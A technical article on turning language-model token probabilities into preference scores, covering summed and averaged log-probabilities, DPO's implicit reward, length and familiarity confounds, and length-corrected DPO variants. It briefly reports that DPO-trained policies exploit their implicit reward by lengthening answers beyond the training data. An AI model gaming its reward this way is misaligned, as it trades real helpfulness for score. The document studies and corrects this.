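# Length, Fluency and Familiarity Confounds in Preference Scores Built from Token Probabilities

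## How token probabilities are turned into preference scores

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear in a finished passage gives a probability for the whole passage. Researchers built language models to generate text, but they also use them to judge it, on the assumption that an answer to which the model assigns a higher probability is more likely to be good. A likelihood-derived score is any number computed from these token probabilities and used to rank texts.

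Developers use such scores throughout the production of a modern chatbot. Builders of training sets discard web pages that a model predicts too poorly. Benchmark software grades a multiple-choice question by checking which answer has the highest probability under the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training a model on human choices between responses, uses a ratio of two probabilities as the reward for a response. Some automatic judges base their verdict on the probability of a single word, such as "Yes".

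These probabilities also depend on a text's length, its phrasing, and how often similar text appeared in the model's training data. Several formulas are used to turn token probabilities into a score, and how much each factor matters depends on the formula.

### From tokens to the probability of a text

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation as it runs in their widely used benchmark library. The software joins the prompt and the answer into one sequence and passes it through the model once. At each position the model outputs a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The software then looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, takes its logarithm, and adds up the logarithms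 over the answer. The prompt's tokens serve as context and contribute nothing to the total. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

π stands for the model, and the logarithms are natural. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 1, −0.69 means about 1 in 2, and −2.3 means about 1 in 10.

Many commercial interfaces do not expose log-probabilities, so outsiders cannot compute these scores for their models. Another problem is that a tokenizer may split the joined text differently from the separate prompt and answer, so the model can end up scoring a sequence of tokens unlike those it usually saw in training. Biderman and colleagues avoid most of these mismatches by moving a trailing space from the prompt to the answer.

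One invented example illustrates all the formulas. Someone asks how to descale a kettle. Answer A is to boil vinegar and water, then rinse, and it takes 10 tokens. Answer B takes 40 tokens, opening with a friendly line and then giving the proportions and soaking time. The model assigns an average log-probability of −0.8 to A's tokens and −0.5 to B's.

### Sums, averages and perplexity

The simplest score is the summed log-probability. It is −8 for A and −20 for B, which correspond to probabilities of about one in 3,000 and one in 485 million. Each additional token can lower the sum but never raise it, because no token has a probability above one. To match A's score, B's 40 tokens would have to average −0.2, a probability of about 82 percent each. Biderman and colleagues point out that when benchmark answers differ in length, scoring by the sum may frequently select the shortest.

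Length normalization divides the sum by the number of tokens to give the average log-probability. This is −0.8 for A and −0.5 for B, so B now scores higher. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is 2.23 for A and 1.65 for B. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model was, in effect, choosing among at each step. Low perplexity means predictable text, and ranking by low perplexity gives the same order as ranking by high average log-probability. Data filters usually use perplexity. In preference training, SimPO, a DPO variant surveyed in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), uses the average log-probability, multiplied by a constant, as its reward.

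An average per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose another model's tokenizer splits answer A into 16 tokens instead of 10, and this model gives the whole answer the same total of −8. The average is now −0.5, the same as B's, although the text of A has not changed. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for benchmark scoring, describes this dependence as the usual argument for dividing by characters instead, and adds that the two kinds of division differ little in practice when the answers are fairly long or similar in length. Dividing by bytes has the same purpose. *TokEval* (2026) defines bits per byte as the total negative log-probability divided by ln 2 (which converts it to bits) and by the byte length of the original text. If A occupies 50 bytes, its total of −8 gives about 0.23 bits per byte, however the tokenizer splits it.

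When a document is longer than a model's context window, splitting or truncating it can distort its score. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which scoring long documents in non-overlapping windows skewed perplexity in favor of models with longer context windows. If a document is truncated, bits per byte must be calculated from only the bytes the model scored. Including the rest makes the score too low, so the text looks more predictable than it is.

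Some scores are a compromise between the sum and the average. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) compares both with a penalized score, PenLP, which divides the sum by ((5 + n) / 6) raised to a power α. PenLP equals the sum at α = 0 and behaves much like an average at α = 1, though it penalizes short texts less. In the kettle example, A scores higher than B when α is below about 0.83 and lower when α is above it, so the preference depends on a setting that a user might copy from someone else's code.

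### The reference model and the reward in DPO

Another family of scores uses two models to measure how much more probable a text has become. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The reference model is a frozen model, usually the policy's starting point. The log-ratio is the text's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model.

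Suppose the averages above came from the policy, and the reference model gives A's tokens an average log-probability of −1.0 and B's −0.57. The reference totals are then −10 and −22.8, and the summed log-ratios are 2.0 for A and 2.8 for B, so training has made A about 7 times as probable as it was and B about 16 times. B scores higher on the summed log-ratio, but A scores higher on the average log-ratio, with 0.20 per token against B's 0.07.

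DPO uses the summed version, and the reason lies in its derivation, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. It begins with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. This assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person choosing y₁ over y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

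Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the odds, and the derivation relies on this. The assumption that preferences follow from hidden rewards is a strong one. As Raheja and Pochhi note, human preferences are sometimes circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of hidden rewards can reproduce that.

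The next ingredient is the goal of training. The policy should earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average summed log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. The constant β sets the price of straying. Some algebra turns the whole objective into −β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β log Z(x), where

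π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, the best policy is π_opt, the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt.

Solving the same equation for the reward gives

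r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and in the Bradley-Terry difference it cancels. What remains requires only log-probabilities. DPO puts the policy in training in the place of π_opt and minimizes, over pairs of a chosen and a rejected response,

loss = −log σ(β · (log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response))

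The implicit reward is the log-ratio multiplied by β. With β = 0.1, A's implicit reward is 0.20 and B's is 0.28, and the model predicts that a person would choose B 52 percent of the time. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.73, slightly above the 0.69 for a 50-50 guess, and the next training step raises A's log-ratio relative to B's. The loss has no explicit term for the number of tokens, but each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so length can still affect the loss.

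The theory does not justify comparing the implicit rewards of answers to different prompts, because the derivation drops Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt. The reward equation is exact only for the optimal policy, which real training at best approximates. Raheja and Pochhi add that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses with very low probability under the reference model.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. But an explicit model computes its score by applying an added layer to the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, while an implicit model uses the probabilities of the response's tokens. Judges that take their verdict from the probability of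 "Yes" fall somewhere in between. Their verdict is a token probability, but the judged text is only context, so the score includes no sum over its tokens that would grow or shrink with its length. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, these judges behaved much like explicit reward models.

Subtracting a baseline has uses outside DPO. For multiple-choice questions, *Surface Form Competition* (2021) proposes a score that corrects for how probable the same model finds an answer phrase without the question. SLOR, a score from linguistics, takes a sentence's log-probability under the model, subtracts the log-probability it would have if its words occurred independently, each at its own frequency, and divides by length. SLOR has the form of an average log-ratio with a very crude reference model.

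### One pair of answers, two winners

| Score | A (10 tokens) | B (40 tokens) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −8 | −20 | A |
| Average log-probability | −0.8 | −0.5 | B |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.23 | 1.65 | B |
| Summed log-ratio | 2.0 | 2.8 | B |
| Average log-ratio | 0.20 | 0.07 | A |

Every row uses the same answers and models. A wins on the summed log-probability. It loses if we only divide by length or only subtract the reference model's log-probability, but wins again if we do both. All four scores are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The sum measures how likely the model is to produce exactly this answer, and the average measures how predictable the answer is token by token. The summed log-ratio measures how much training has raised the probability of the whole answer, and the average log-ratio measures how much it has raised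 the probability of a typical token.

B's lead on the average was already present in the reference model. B was ahead by 0.43 per token before preference training and by 0.30 after it. Per token, the policy therefore moved away from favoring answers like B, though someone who saw only the policy's averages might conclude that it had learned to favor them.

Published evaluations mix these formulas. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) scores one benchmark of grammatical sentence pairs by the raw sum of log-probabilities, five others by log-probability per character, and three more by subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question. This can be reasonable, since correcting for length changes little when the candidates are nearly equal in length. Still, an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

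Changing the whole evaluation setup can matter even more. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored six Norwegian models under two setups, and the rankings largely reversed (rank correlation −0.6). One setup used raw sums over full answer texts, and the other used per-character scores. The comparison does not isolate the effect of normalization, because the model in the second setup chose among option letters, which are all equally long, so dividing by length can hardly have changed anything. The setups also differed in their metric and in how they combined tasks.

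### What makes a property a confound

A confound is a property that changes the score without a matching change in quality. Suppose B's friendly opening is a stock phrase that the model predicts almost perfectly. The phrase raises B's average log-probability but doesn't help with the kettle, so its predictability confounds the score. The sentence about soaking time may also raise the score, but that isn't a confound if the increase is proportional to how much the sentence helps.

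Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) study one narrow kind of quality, grammaticality, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They argue that a sentence's probability reflects both how likely people are to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it correctly. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because pronouns are more common than the name Cordelia, though both sentences are grammatical. A model could therefore give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than the correct sentence about Cordelia, even if it had learned the grammar. GPT-2, an older model, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", which is consistent with people seldom writing about several moons.

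Their solution is to use minimal pairs, in which two sentences have nearly the same message but one contains a single error. On 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, they confirmed that differences in log-probability within such pairs track differences in human judgments, while probability separates unpaired good and bad sentences poorly. This is awkward for preference scores because A and B, like most pairs of responses, differ in length, content and tone, and so are far from a minimal pair.

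Three confounds matter most for likelihood-derived scores.

**Length**, the number of tokens, affects preference scores that sum over tokens. A summed log-probability falls with every added token, whereas a summed log-ratio grows with length if training has raised the average log-probability per token. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this direct effect, but not the effects of other features that tend to accompany length, such as stock openings.

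**Wording**, or fluency, is the choice among ways of expressing the same content. Razin and colleagues show that raising the implicit reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) observe in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that users often rate an eloquent, well-formatted answer above a more helpful one, so some of this confound may already be in the labels.

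**Familiarity** is how predictable a text is to a given model, often because similar text was common in its training data. The same sentence can therefore be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another. Word frequency is the simplest form of familiarity. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) report that sentence length and word frequency significantly affect model probabilities, while human acceptability judgments are largely robust to both. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) accordingly treats both as noise, which SLOR filters out.

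Wording and familiarity are easy to confuse because changing "start" to "commence" alters both. Scoring the same text with a second model changes its familiarity but not its wording. Paraphrasing with equally common words changes the wording and keeps familiarity roughly constant. A log-ratio of the two models' probabilities already removes some of the effect of familiarity, because a phrase to which both models assign the same probability adds nothing to it.

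Length is the hardest of the three to call a confound, because a longer answer may contain more information. B's extra 30 tokens include a pleasantry but also the proportions and the soaking time, and a fixed penalty per token applies equally to all of them. In the two human preference datasets that Park and colleagues examined, the responses people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in assistant dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries). We can't tell from averages like these whether people preferred the extra content or the extra words.

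## Testing an implicit reward for length dependence

The people who labeled those two datasets chose responses that were only slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected, but models trained on their choices with DPO lengthen their answers far more. Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward and found that it hardly depended on length on the preference dataset but depended on it strongly on the model's own answers. A developer who checks the reward only on preference pairs can therefore miss this length dependence.

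### Running the regression

The test requires the policy, the reference model, preference pairs held out of training, and responses sampled from the policy for the same prompts.

1. For every response, compute the implicit reward r (β times the summed log-ratio) and count the tokens n.
2. Fit the line r = a + γn by least squares, once on the preference pairs, keeping chosen and rejected responses apart, and once on the on-policy responses.
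3. For each fit, record the slope γ and R², the share of the variance in reward that the line accounts for.

If R² is near zero on the pairs and large on the on-policy responses, the reward depends on length in the responses that matter for the policy's behavior. Multiplying every reward by a constant leaves R² unchanged, so R² can be compared between models trained with different values of β. R² doesn't show whether the reward rises or falls with length, so the slope is needed too. Leaving out responses that hit the generation limit also helps, because they bunch up at one length and distort the fitted line.

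*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same regression without the constant a. When the constant is left out, some statistical software measures variance around zero instead of around the mean, which can give a high R² merely because the average reward is far from zero.

Pooling responses across prompts causes a subtler error, because some questions call for long answers and implicit rewards for different prompts are not strictly comparable. Sampling several responses per prompt, and subtracting each prompt's average length and average reward before fitting, removes both problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), five explicit reward models scored 64 responses to each of several hundred general instructions. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.316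 in absolute value across the pooled responses, but only 0.103 within prompts. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one when the score is used to choose among answers to the same question.

### The original result

Park and colleagues trained the open model Pythia 2.8B separately on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues and on TL;DR, a set of human-judged summaries of Reddit posts. The gap of a few tokens between chosen and rejected responses is small compared with the standard deviation in length, which is about 74 tokens in HH and 14 in TL;DR.

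They trained with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled 256 answers from each model. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the datasets, and many were longer than almost any in the preference pairs. Lower values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference model, gave longer answers. In an HH run with β = 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length relative to the starting model within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, though its answers kept getting longer.

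The regression used models trained with β = 0.1. Length and implicit reward had little or no correlation on the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance in reward on each model's own answers. Park and colleagues conclude that the policy exploits its reward outside the range of the training data, much as a policy trained by reinforcement learning can exploit flaws in a separate reward model. This was surprising because DPO never computes its reward on new answers during training.

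That range includes models trained with R-DPO, their variant of DPO with a length penalty. All the penalized models had a clear length bias on their own answers. Under a strong penalty, the correlation on the dataset turned negative, as expected, because R-DPO subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward that the log-ratio has to match. Someone who tested the reward only on the dataset would conclude that the penalty had made it favor short answers.

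The penalized models nevertheless wrote much shorter answers than ordinary DPO models, close in length to those of the model before preference training. On-policy R² measures how closely reward follows length among the answers a model gives, whatever their average length, so a high value does not show that the model is verbose. Testing whether training lengthened the answers also requires counting their tokens.

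### Why the model's own answers show a slope

Part of this pattern would arise even if nobody preferred long answers. Park and colleagues do not make the argument that follows, which comes from the definition of the log-ratio. *From r to Q* (2024) writes the DPO reward as a sum over tokens:

log-ratio(y) = Σₜ log(π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎))

When the policy samples the next token, the expected addition to the summed log-ratio, given the text so far, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over possible next tokens, weighted by their probability under π. This average is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model at that position. It is never negative, and it is zero only if both models assign the same probabilities to the next token. The summed log-ratio of text sampled from the policy therefore tends to increase with length.

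If the reference model writes the text instead, its probabilities supply the weights, and the expected addition is a KL divergence with a minus sign. For text from some third source q, such as the people or models that produced a preference dataset, the addition is the difference between two divergences:

| Source of the text | Expected addition to the log-ratio from the next token | Sign |
|---|---|---|
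| Policy | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | zero or positive |
| Reference model | −KL(π_ref ‖ π) | zero or negative |
| Fixed dataset q | KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π) | either |

The last line is positive where training has brought the policy closer to the dataset's text than the reference model was, and negative where it has moved the policy away. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO begins. Chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their expected reward is roughly a negative KL divergence and falls as training proceeds. This helps explain why rewards on the dataset need not rise with length, while rewards on the policy's answers do. *LaSeR* (2025) shows this rise clearly in long outputs, plotting it for 32 reasoning traces that a 7-billion-parameter model generated for one competition problem.

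A rough calculation shows that the effect is not small. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently, with mean d and standard deviation s, and has nothing to do with how long the answer will be. Then

R² = d² · Var(n) / (d² · Var(n) + s² · mean(n))

When the policy has changed only a little, d is about s²/2. With invented but ordinary values (s = 0.25, answers averaging 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 75), R² is 0.37. This is in the middle of Park and colleagues' range, even though the policy in this example has no length preference.

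The argument does not guarantee a positive slope, because it applies to text in progress, while the regression compares finished answers. Suppose the only effect of training was to raise the chance of stopping after each token from 10 to 20 percent. Each extra token in a finished answer then adds log(0.8 / 0.9), or about −0.12, to the log-ratio, so longer answers get lower rewards even though the KL divergence is positive at every position. For the same reason, the minus sign in the table's second row does not guarantee a negative slope across finished answers from the reference model.

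There is also evidence that accumulation isn't the whole explanation. In the rough calculation, R² rises as the policy moves further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite when they ran the regression on TL;DR summaries from Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, saving several checkpoints in each training run. R² was higher when a large β kept the policy close to the reference model, and higher for weaker models, most clearly the smallest. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies more on simple features of the data, such as length. A change in the spread of answer lengths could account for some of this, so the evidence is only suggestive.

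A positive R² on on-policy responses is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model has learned to prefer longer answers. A second DPO run on pairs whose two responses have equal lengths would provide a better baseline. Such pairs do not directly reward longer answers, so any slope that remains on that model's own responses comes largely from accumulation or from features that correlate with length. The concern is the amount by which the ordinary run's slope exceeds this baseline.

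### Results on larger models

Park and colleagues tested one model size, and the doubling of length they found does not occur in every model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 response pairs. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, DPO lengthened Tulu2-13B's average answer by 42 percent, from 262 to 372 tokens. Llama3-8B-Instruct averaged 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after it. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model was stable because Meta, its developer, had already put it through several rounds of preference training.

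Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, repeated the regression on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They improved the test by measuring each answer's length, in standard deviations, relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt. A long answer therefore doesn't count as long if the prompt calls for one. This also removes much of the accumulation effect, since an answer of typical length for its prompt has a relative length of about zero, whether it has 50 tokens or 500.

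The paper compares four training methods. DPO and SimPO learn from chosen and rejected responses. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their scores. QRPO, the method the paper proposes, converts each response's score to a rank among the reference model's responses, then fits that response's log-ratio to the converted score. ArmoRM, an explicit reward model, supplies all the scores and determines which responses count as chosen for DPO and SimPO.

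The DPO policy again had a positive slope. The SimPO policy also had one, which surprised the authors, and it was about as steep even though SimPO's answers were shorter on average. REBEL and QRPO showed much less of a trend.

### Biased labels or a summed reward

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) describes two explanations researchers give for why DPO favors long answers. The first is that people and automatic judges tend to choose longer answers, and the model learns this preference from their labels. The second is that the algorithm adds up log-ratios over tokens, so an answer's length can affect the size of its reward.

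The case that preference labels cause length dependence starts with explicit reward models. In the older approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train such a model on preference data, then train the policy to raise its score. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on HH and used it to score 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned model. Longer answers got clearly higher scores, which the researchers attribute to data in which annotators may have favored length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) compares outputs of similar length before and after reinforcement learning. Across six settings, only 2 to 57 percent of the gain in reward remained with length held fixed. Explicit reward models don't add up token probabilities, so the sum can't be responsible for either result.

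The length bias in labels is visible without training a model. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate by Findeis and others, who had a language model label pairs by a principle that favors longer responses. Its choices matched 57.1 percent of human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, and 57.7 percent of human labels in PRISM, another dataset. These rates are not far above chance, but a model can easily learn a slight preference from tens of thousands of pairs.

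*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes close to a direct test by comparing two models trained with DPO. One was trained on labels based on the size of the model that wrote each response, and the other on labels from GPT-4o, a judge likely to favor length. The second model's answers were about 200 characters longer on average. Since both models were trained with DPO, the summed reward alone can't explain the difference.

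The case against the algorithm rests mostly on how the summed reward is calculated. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, states that under this reward the gap between two responses grows with the number of tokens. Suppose training has raised every token's log-ratio to 0.05 in both a 10-token answer and a 40-token answer. With β = 0.1, their rewards are 0.05 and 0.20, and the difference is due entirely to length.

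The direction of the length effect is less certain than the usual account implies. Summing log-ratios over tokens magnifies differences in length, but the sign of the average log-ratio determines whether the reward favors longer or shorter answers. If every token's log-ratio were −0.05, for example, the shorter answer would have the higher reward. Negative averages are common because the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses often both fall during DPO training, as Rafailov and colleagues discuss.

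Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer, and that these pairs then contribute more to training. But their gradient formula multiplies each pair's contribution by σ(−Δ), where Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so overestimating Δ reduces the pair's weight. A longer answer also gives the update more tokens to change, and which of these two effects is larger depends on the pair.

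They also ran an experiment. From UltraFeedback they extracted two sets of 27,000 pairs, selected only by length. In the long set the chosen answer is always longer than the rejected one, and in the short set it is always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B with plain DPO on each set and on the full dataset, then tested the models on five benchmarks:

| Training data | GSM8K (math) | IFEval (following instructions) | PiQA (physical common sense) | MMLU (exam questions) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Average |
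|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.56 | 37.17 | 81.39 | 55.53 | 33.78 | 49.69 |
| Long set | 41.24 | 37.89 | 81.28 | 55.86 | 38.68 | 50.99 |
| Short set | 34.50 | 6.00 | 77.09 | 54.87 | 30.48 | 40.59 |
| Full dataset | 42.61 | 43.76 | 81.77 | 55.85 | 35.86 | 51.97 |

Training on the long set raised the average score slightly, while training on the short set lowered it severely. IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, accounts for about 60 percent of the gap between the two averages. MMLU scores hardly changed, so the model trained on the short set seems to have kept its knowledge but lost much of its ability to follow instructions.

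Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the summed reward, which they say underestimates good short answers. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the labels. Every label in the short set favors the shorter answer, so even a method with no sum over tokens could learn from that set to prefer short answers. Selecting pairs by length probably also changes their content, since a long answer that loses to a short one may contain an obvious error, or the prompt may have asked for something brief. The experiment does show that the direction of the length difference in preference data can decide whether DPO helps or harms a model.

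A cleaner design keeps the pairs fixed and changes only how the reward combines tokens. SamPO, the remedy from Lu and colleagues, does this by comparing equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. In *BA-DPO* (2026), however, models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters wrote longer answers after training with SamPO than with ordinary DPO.

The four-method comparison by Matrenok and colleagues is also evidence against the sum being the main cause. DPO, REBEL and QRPO all train a summed log-ratio, but only DPO's policy had a strong length trend. SimPO's policy had the trend too, although SimPO trains on an average. DPO and SimPO both use binary labels. ArmoRM's developers had trained its numerical scores to counteract length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that reducing those scores to "chosen" and "rejected" discards the correction. The comparison can't confirm this, because the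 methods also differ in their loss functions and in the values of β that worked best. Still, the conjecture fits the evidence from explicit reward models better than an explanation based on the sum alone. The labels seem to be the main source of the preference for length, and the sum can amplify it. A developer whose model has grown verbose would benefit from counting how often the longer response is the chosen one before changing the loss.

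## Removing length dependence during preference training

If a preference for length comes mainly from the labels and the summed reward amplifies it, a developer can either correct for the bias in the labels or change the reward. R-DPO and BA-DPO keep DPO's sum but attribute part of each human choice to length, so the policy has less of that choice to learn. Length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO), SimPO and SamPO take the labels as they are and change how the reward combines tokens.

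An invented pair of answers shows how differently these methods behave. The chosen answer has 100 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.05, and the rejected answer has 40 tokens at 0.10 each. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.50 and 0.40. The difference, 0.10, is the logit that DPO passes to the sigmoid function σ. The size of the update depends on the gradient weight, σ(−logit), which is 0.475 here. This weight is 0.5 when the rewards are tied, and it approaches 0 when the chosen answer's reward is far ahead and 1 when it is far behind.

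### Attributing part of the choice to length

Park and colleagues derive R-DPO by subtracting a cost α for every token from DPO's training goal:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − α|y| − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The rest of the derivation runs as before and gives

loss = −log σ(β · (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) + α · (|chosen| − |rejected|))

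The length term has a plus sign because the logit has to account for a choice that a person has already made, although the sign can seem to favor the longer answer. If the chosen answer is longer, the length term accounts for part of the choice, which leaves less for the log-ratios to account for. With α = 0.01, the 60 extra tokens in the example add 0.60, so the logit is 0.70 and the weight falls to 0.332. If the person had chosen the short answer, the term would be −0.60 and the weight would rise. Park and colleagues compare the effect to a separate learning rate for each pair.

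The same derivation shows how strongly a given α penalizes length. Relative to the optimum without the penalty, each extra token multiplies an answer's probability at the optimum by exp(−α/β). For α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this factor is 0.905 per token, which compounds to about 1/400 over 60 tokens. A suitable α therefore depends on β and the typical answer length. Real training stops well short of the optimum. Park and colleagues used values of α from 0.005 to 0.5 in different experiments.

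*BA-DPO* replaces the fixed penalty with a bias parameter θ that it learns from the votes. The developer first declares the attribute to correct for. In the length experiments, an answer counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner:

loss = −log σ(β · (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) + θ · (δ_chosen − δ_rejected))

δ is 1 for a long answer and 0 otherwise. When neither answer is long, the extra term vanishes and the loss is DPO's. θ starts at zero and rises for as long as long answers win more often than the logit predicts. With θ = 0.8, close to the values that training reached, the example's logit is 0.90 and its weight 0.289. An answer ten times as long as its partner would get the same correction of 0.8, whereas R-DPO's correction grows with every token.

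θ needs its own learning rate, because at the policy's tiny rate it would hardly move. The paper tests a single θ for all annotators and a version with a shared mean plus a deviation for each annotator. It also tries fully separate parameters, but only an annotator's own votes update that annotator's parameter, so the average bias rises slowly. With 227 annotators, this version removed only 17 percent of the length that DPO had added, against about half for the other two.

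### Comparing equal amounts of text

LN-DPO comes from Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. It divides each log-ratio by the answer's token count:

loss = −log σ(β · (log-ratio of chosen / |chosen| − log-ratio of rejected / |rejected|))

Ahrabian and colleagues reason that the reference model already offsets some of the effect of length, but that the variance of the log-ratio still grows as answers get longer. Averages are much smaller than sums, so LN-DPO needs a larger β than DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues searched β values between 1.0 and 3.5 for LN-DPO and between 0.01 and 0.5 for DPO. With β = 5, the example's logit is −0.25 and its weight is 0.562.

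SamPO still sums log-ratios, but over the same number of tokens in each answer. It draws 40 of the chosen answer's 100 tokens at random and adds up their log-ratios, which gives 2.0 against the rejected answer's 4.0. With β = 0.1, the logit is −0.20 and the weight is 0.550. If the log-ratios varied from token to token, −0.20 would be the average logit over many draws. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log-ratios and multiplying by the mean length of the two answers to restore the scale, but they preferred sampling because averaging hides the variation among tokens.

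LD-DPO is less drastic. It leaves the log-ratios of the longer answer's tokens unchanged up to the length of the shorter answer, then multiplies the rest by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, the example's logit is −0.05. Autoregressive DPO moves the sum over tokens outside the log σ, so the loss compares the answers piece by piece.

The table applies the main losses to the example. Its last two columns give the gradient's total push on the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens.

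| Loss | Setting | Logit | Gradient weight | Push up on chosen | Push down on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 4.75 | 1.90 |
| R-DPO | β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.332 | 3.32 | 1.33 |
| BA-DPO | β = 0.1, θ = 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.289 | 2.89 | 1.16 |
| SamPO | β = 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.550 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| LN-DPO | β = 5 | −0.25 | 0.562 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

R-DPO and BA-DPO give the pair a smaller gradient weight than DPO does because the chosen answer is longer. SamPO and LN-DPO give it a larger weight than DPO does because the chosen answer scores lower per token than the rejected one.

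The totals look different. All four corrections reduce the push toward the long chosen answer. Under DPO this answer receives 2.5 times the total push of the rejected one merely because it has 2.5 times as many tokens, and R-DPO and BA-DPO preserve that ratio. SamPO and LN-DPO make the two totals equal. (LN-DPO's totals scale with β, so their size is less informative than their ratio.)

How the methods' weights compare also depends on the signs of the log-ratios. Suppose both are negative, as often happens later in DPO training, with −0.05 per token for the chosen answer and −0.10 for the rejected one. DPO then gives the pair a weight of 0.525, while R-DPO, SamPO and LN-DPO now all give it less (0.378, 0.450 and 0.438). The length terms in R-DPO and BA-DPO depend only on the answers' lengths and the labels, but the effect of SamPO or LN-DPO on a given pair can reverse during training.

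### SimPO's average without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, go a step further than LN-DPO and drop the reference model:

loss = −log σ(β · (average log-probability of chosen − average log-probability of rejected) − γ)

The margin γ is a positive constant by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. In the paper's tests, dropping the reference model cut training time by roughly 20 percent and peak memory by about 10 percent.

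Their main argument is that DPO's implicit reward does not match how a model generates text. The reward depends on a reference model, but generation uses only the trained model's own probabilities, so a response can have the higher implicit reward and still be less probable per token. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, the average log-probabilities were in the wrong order for almost half of the pairs whose implicit rewards were in the right order.

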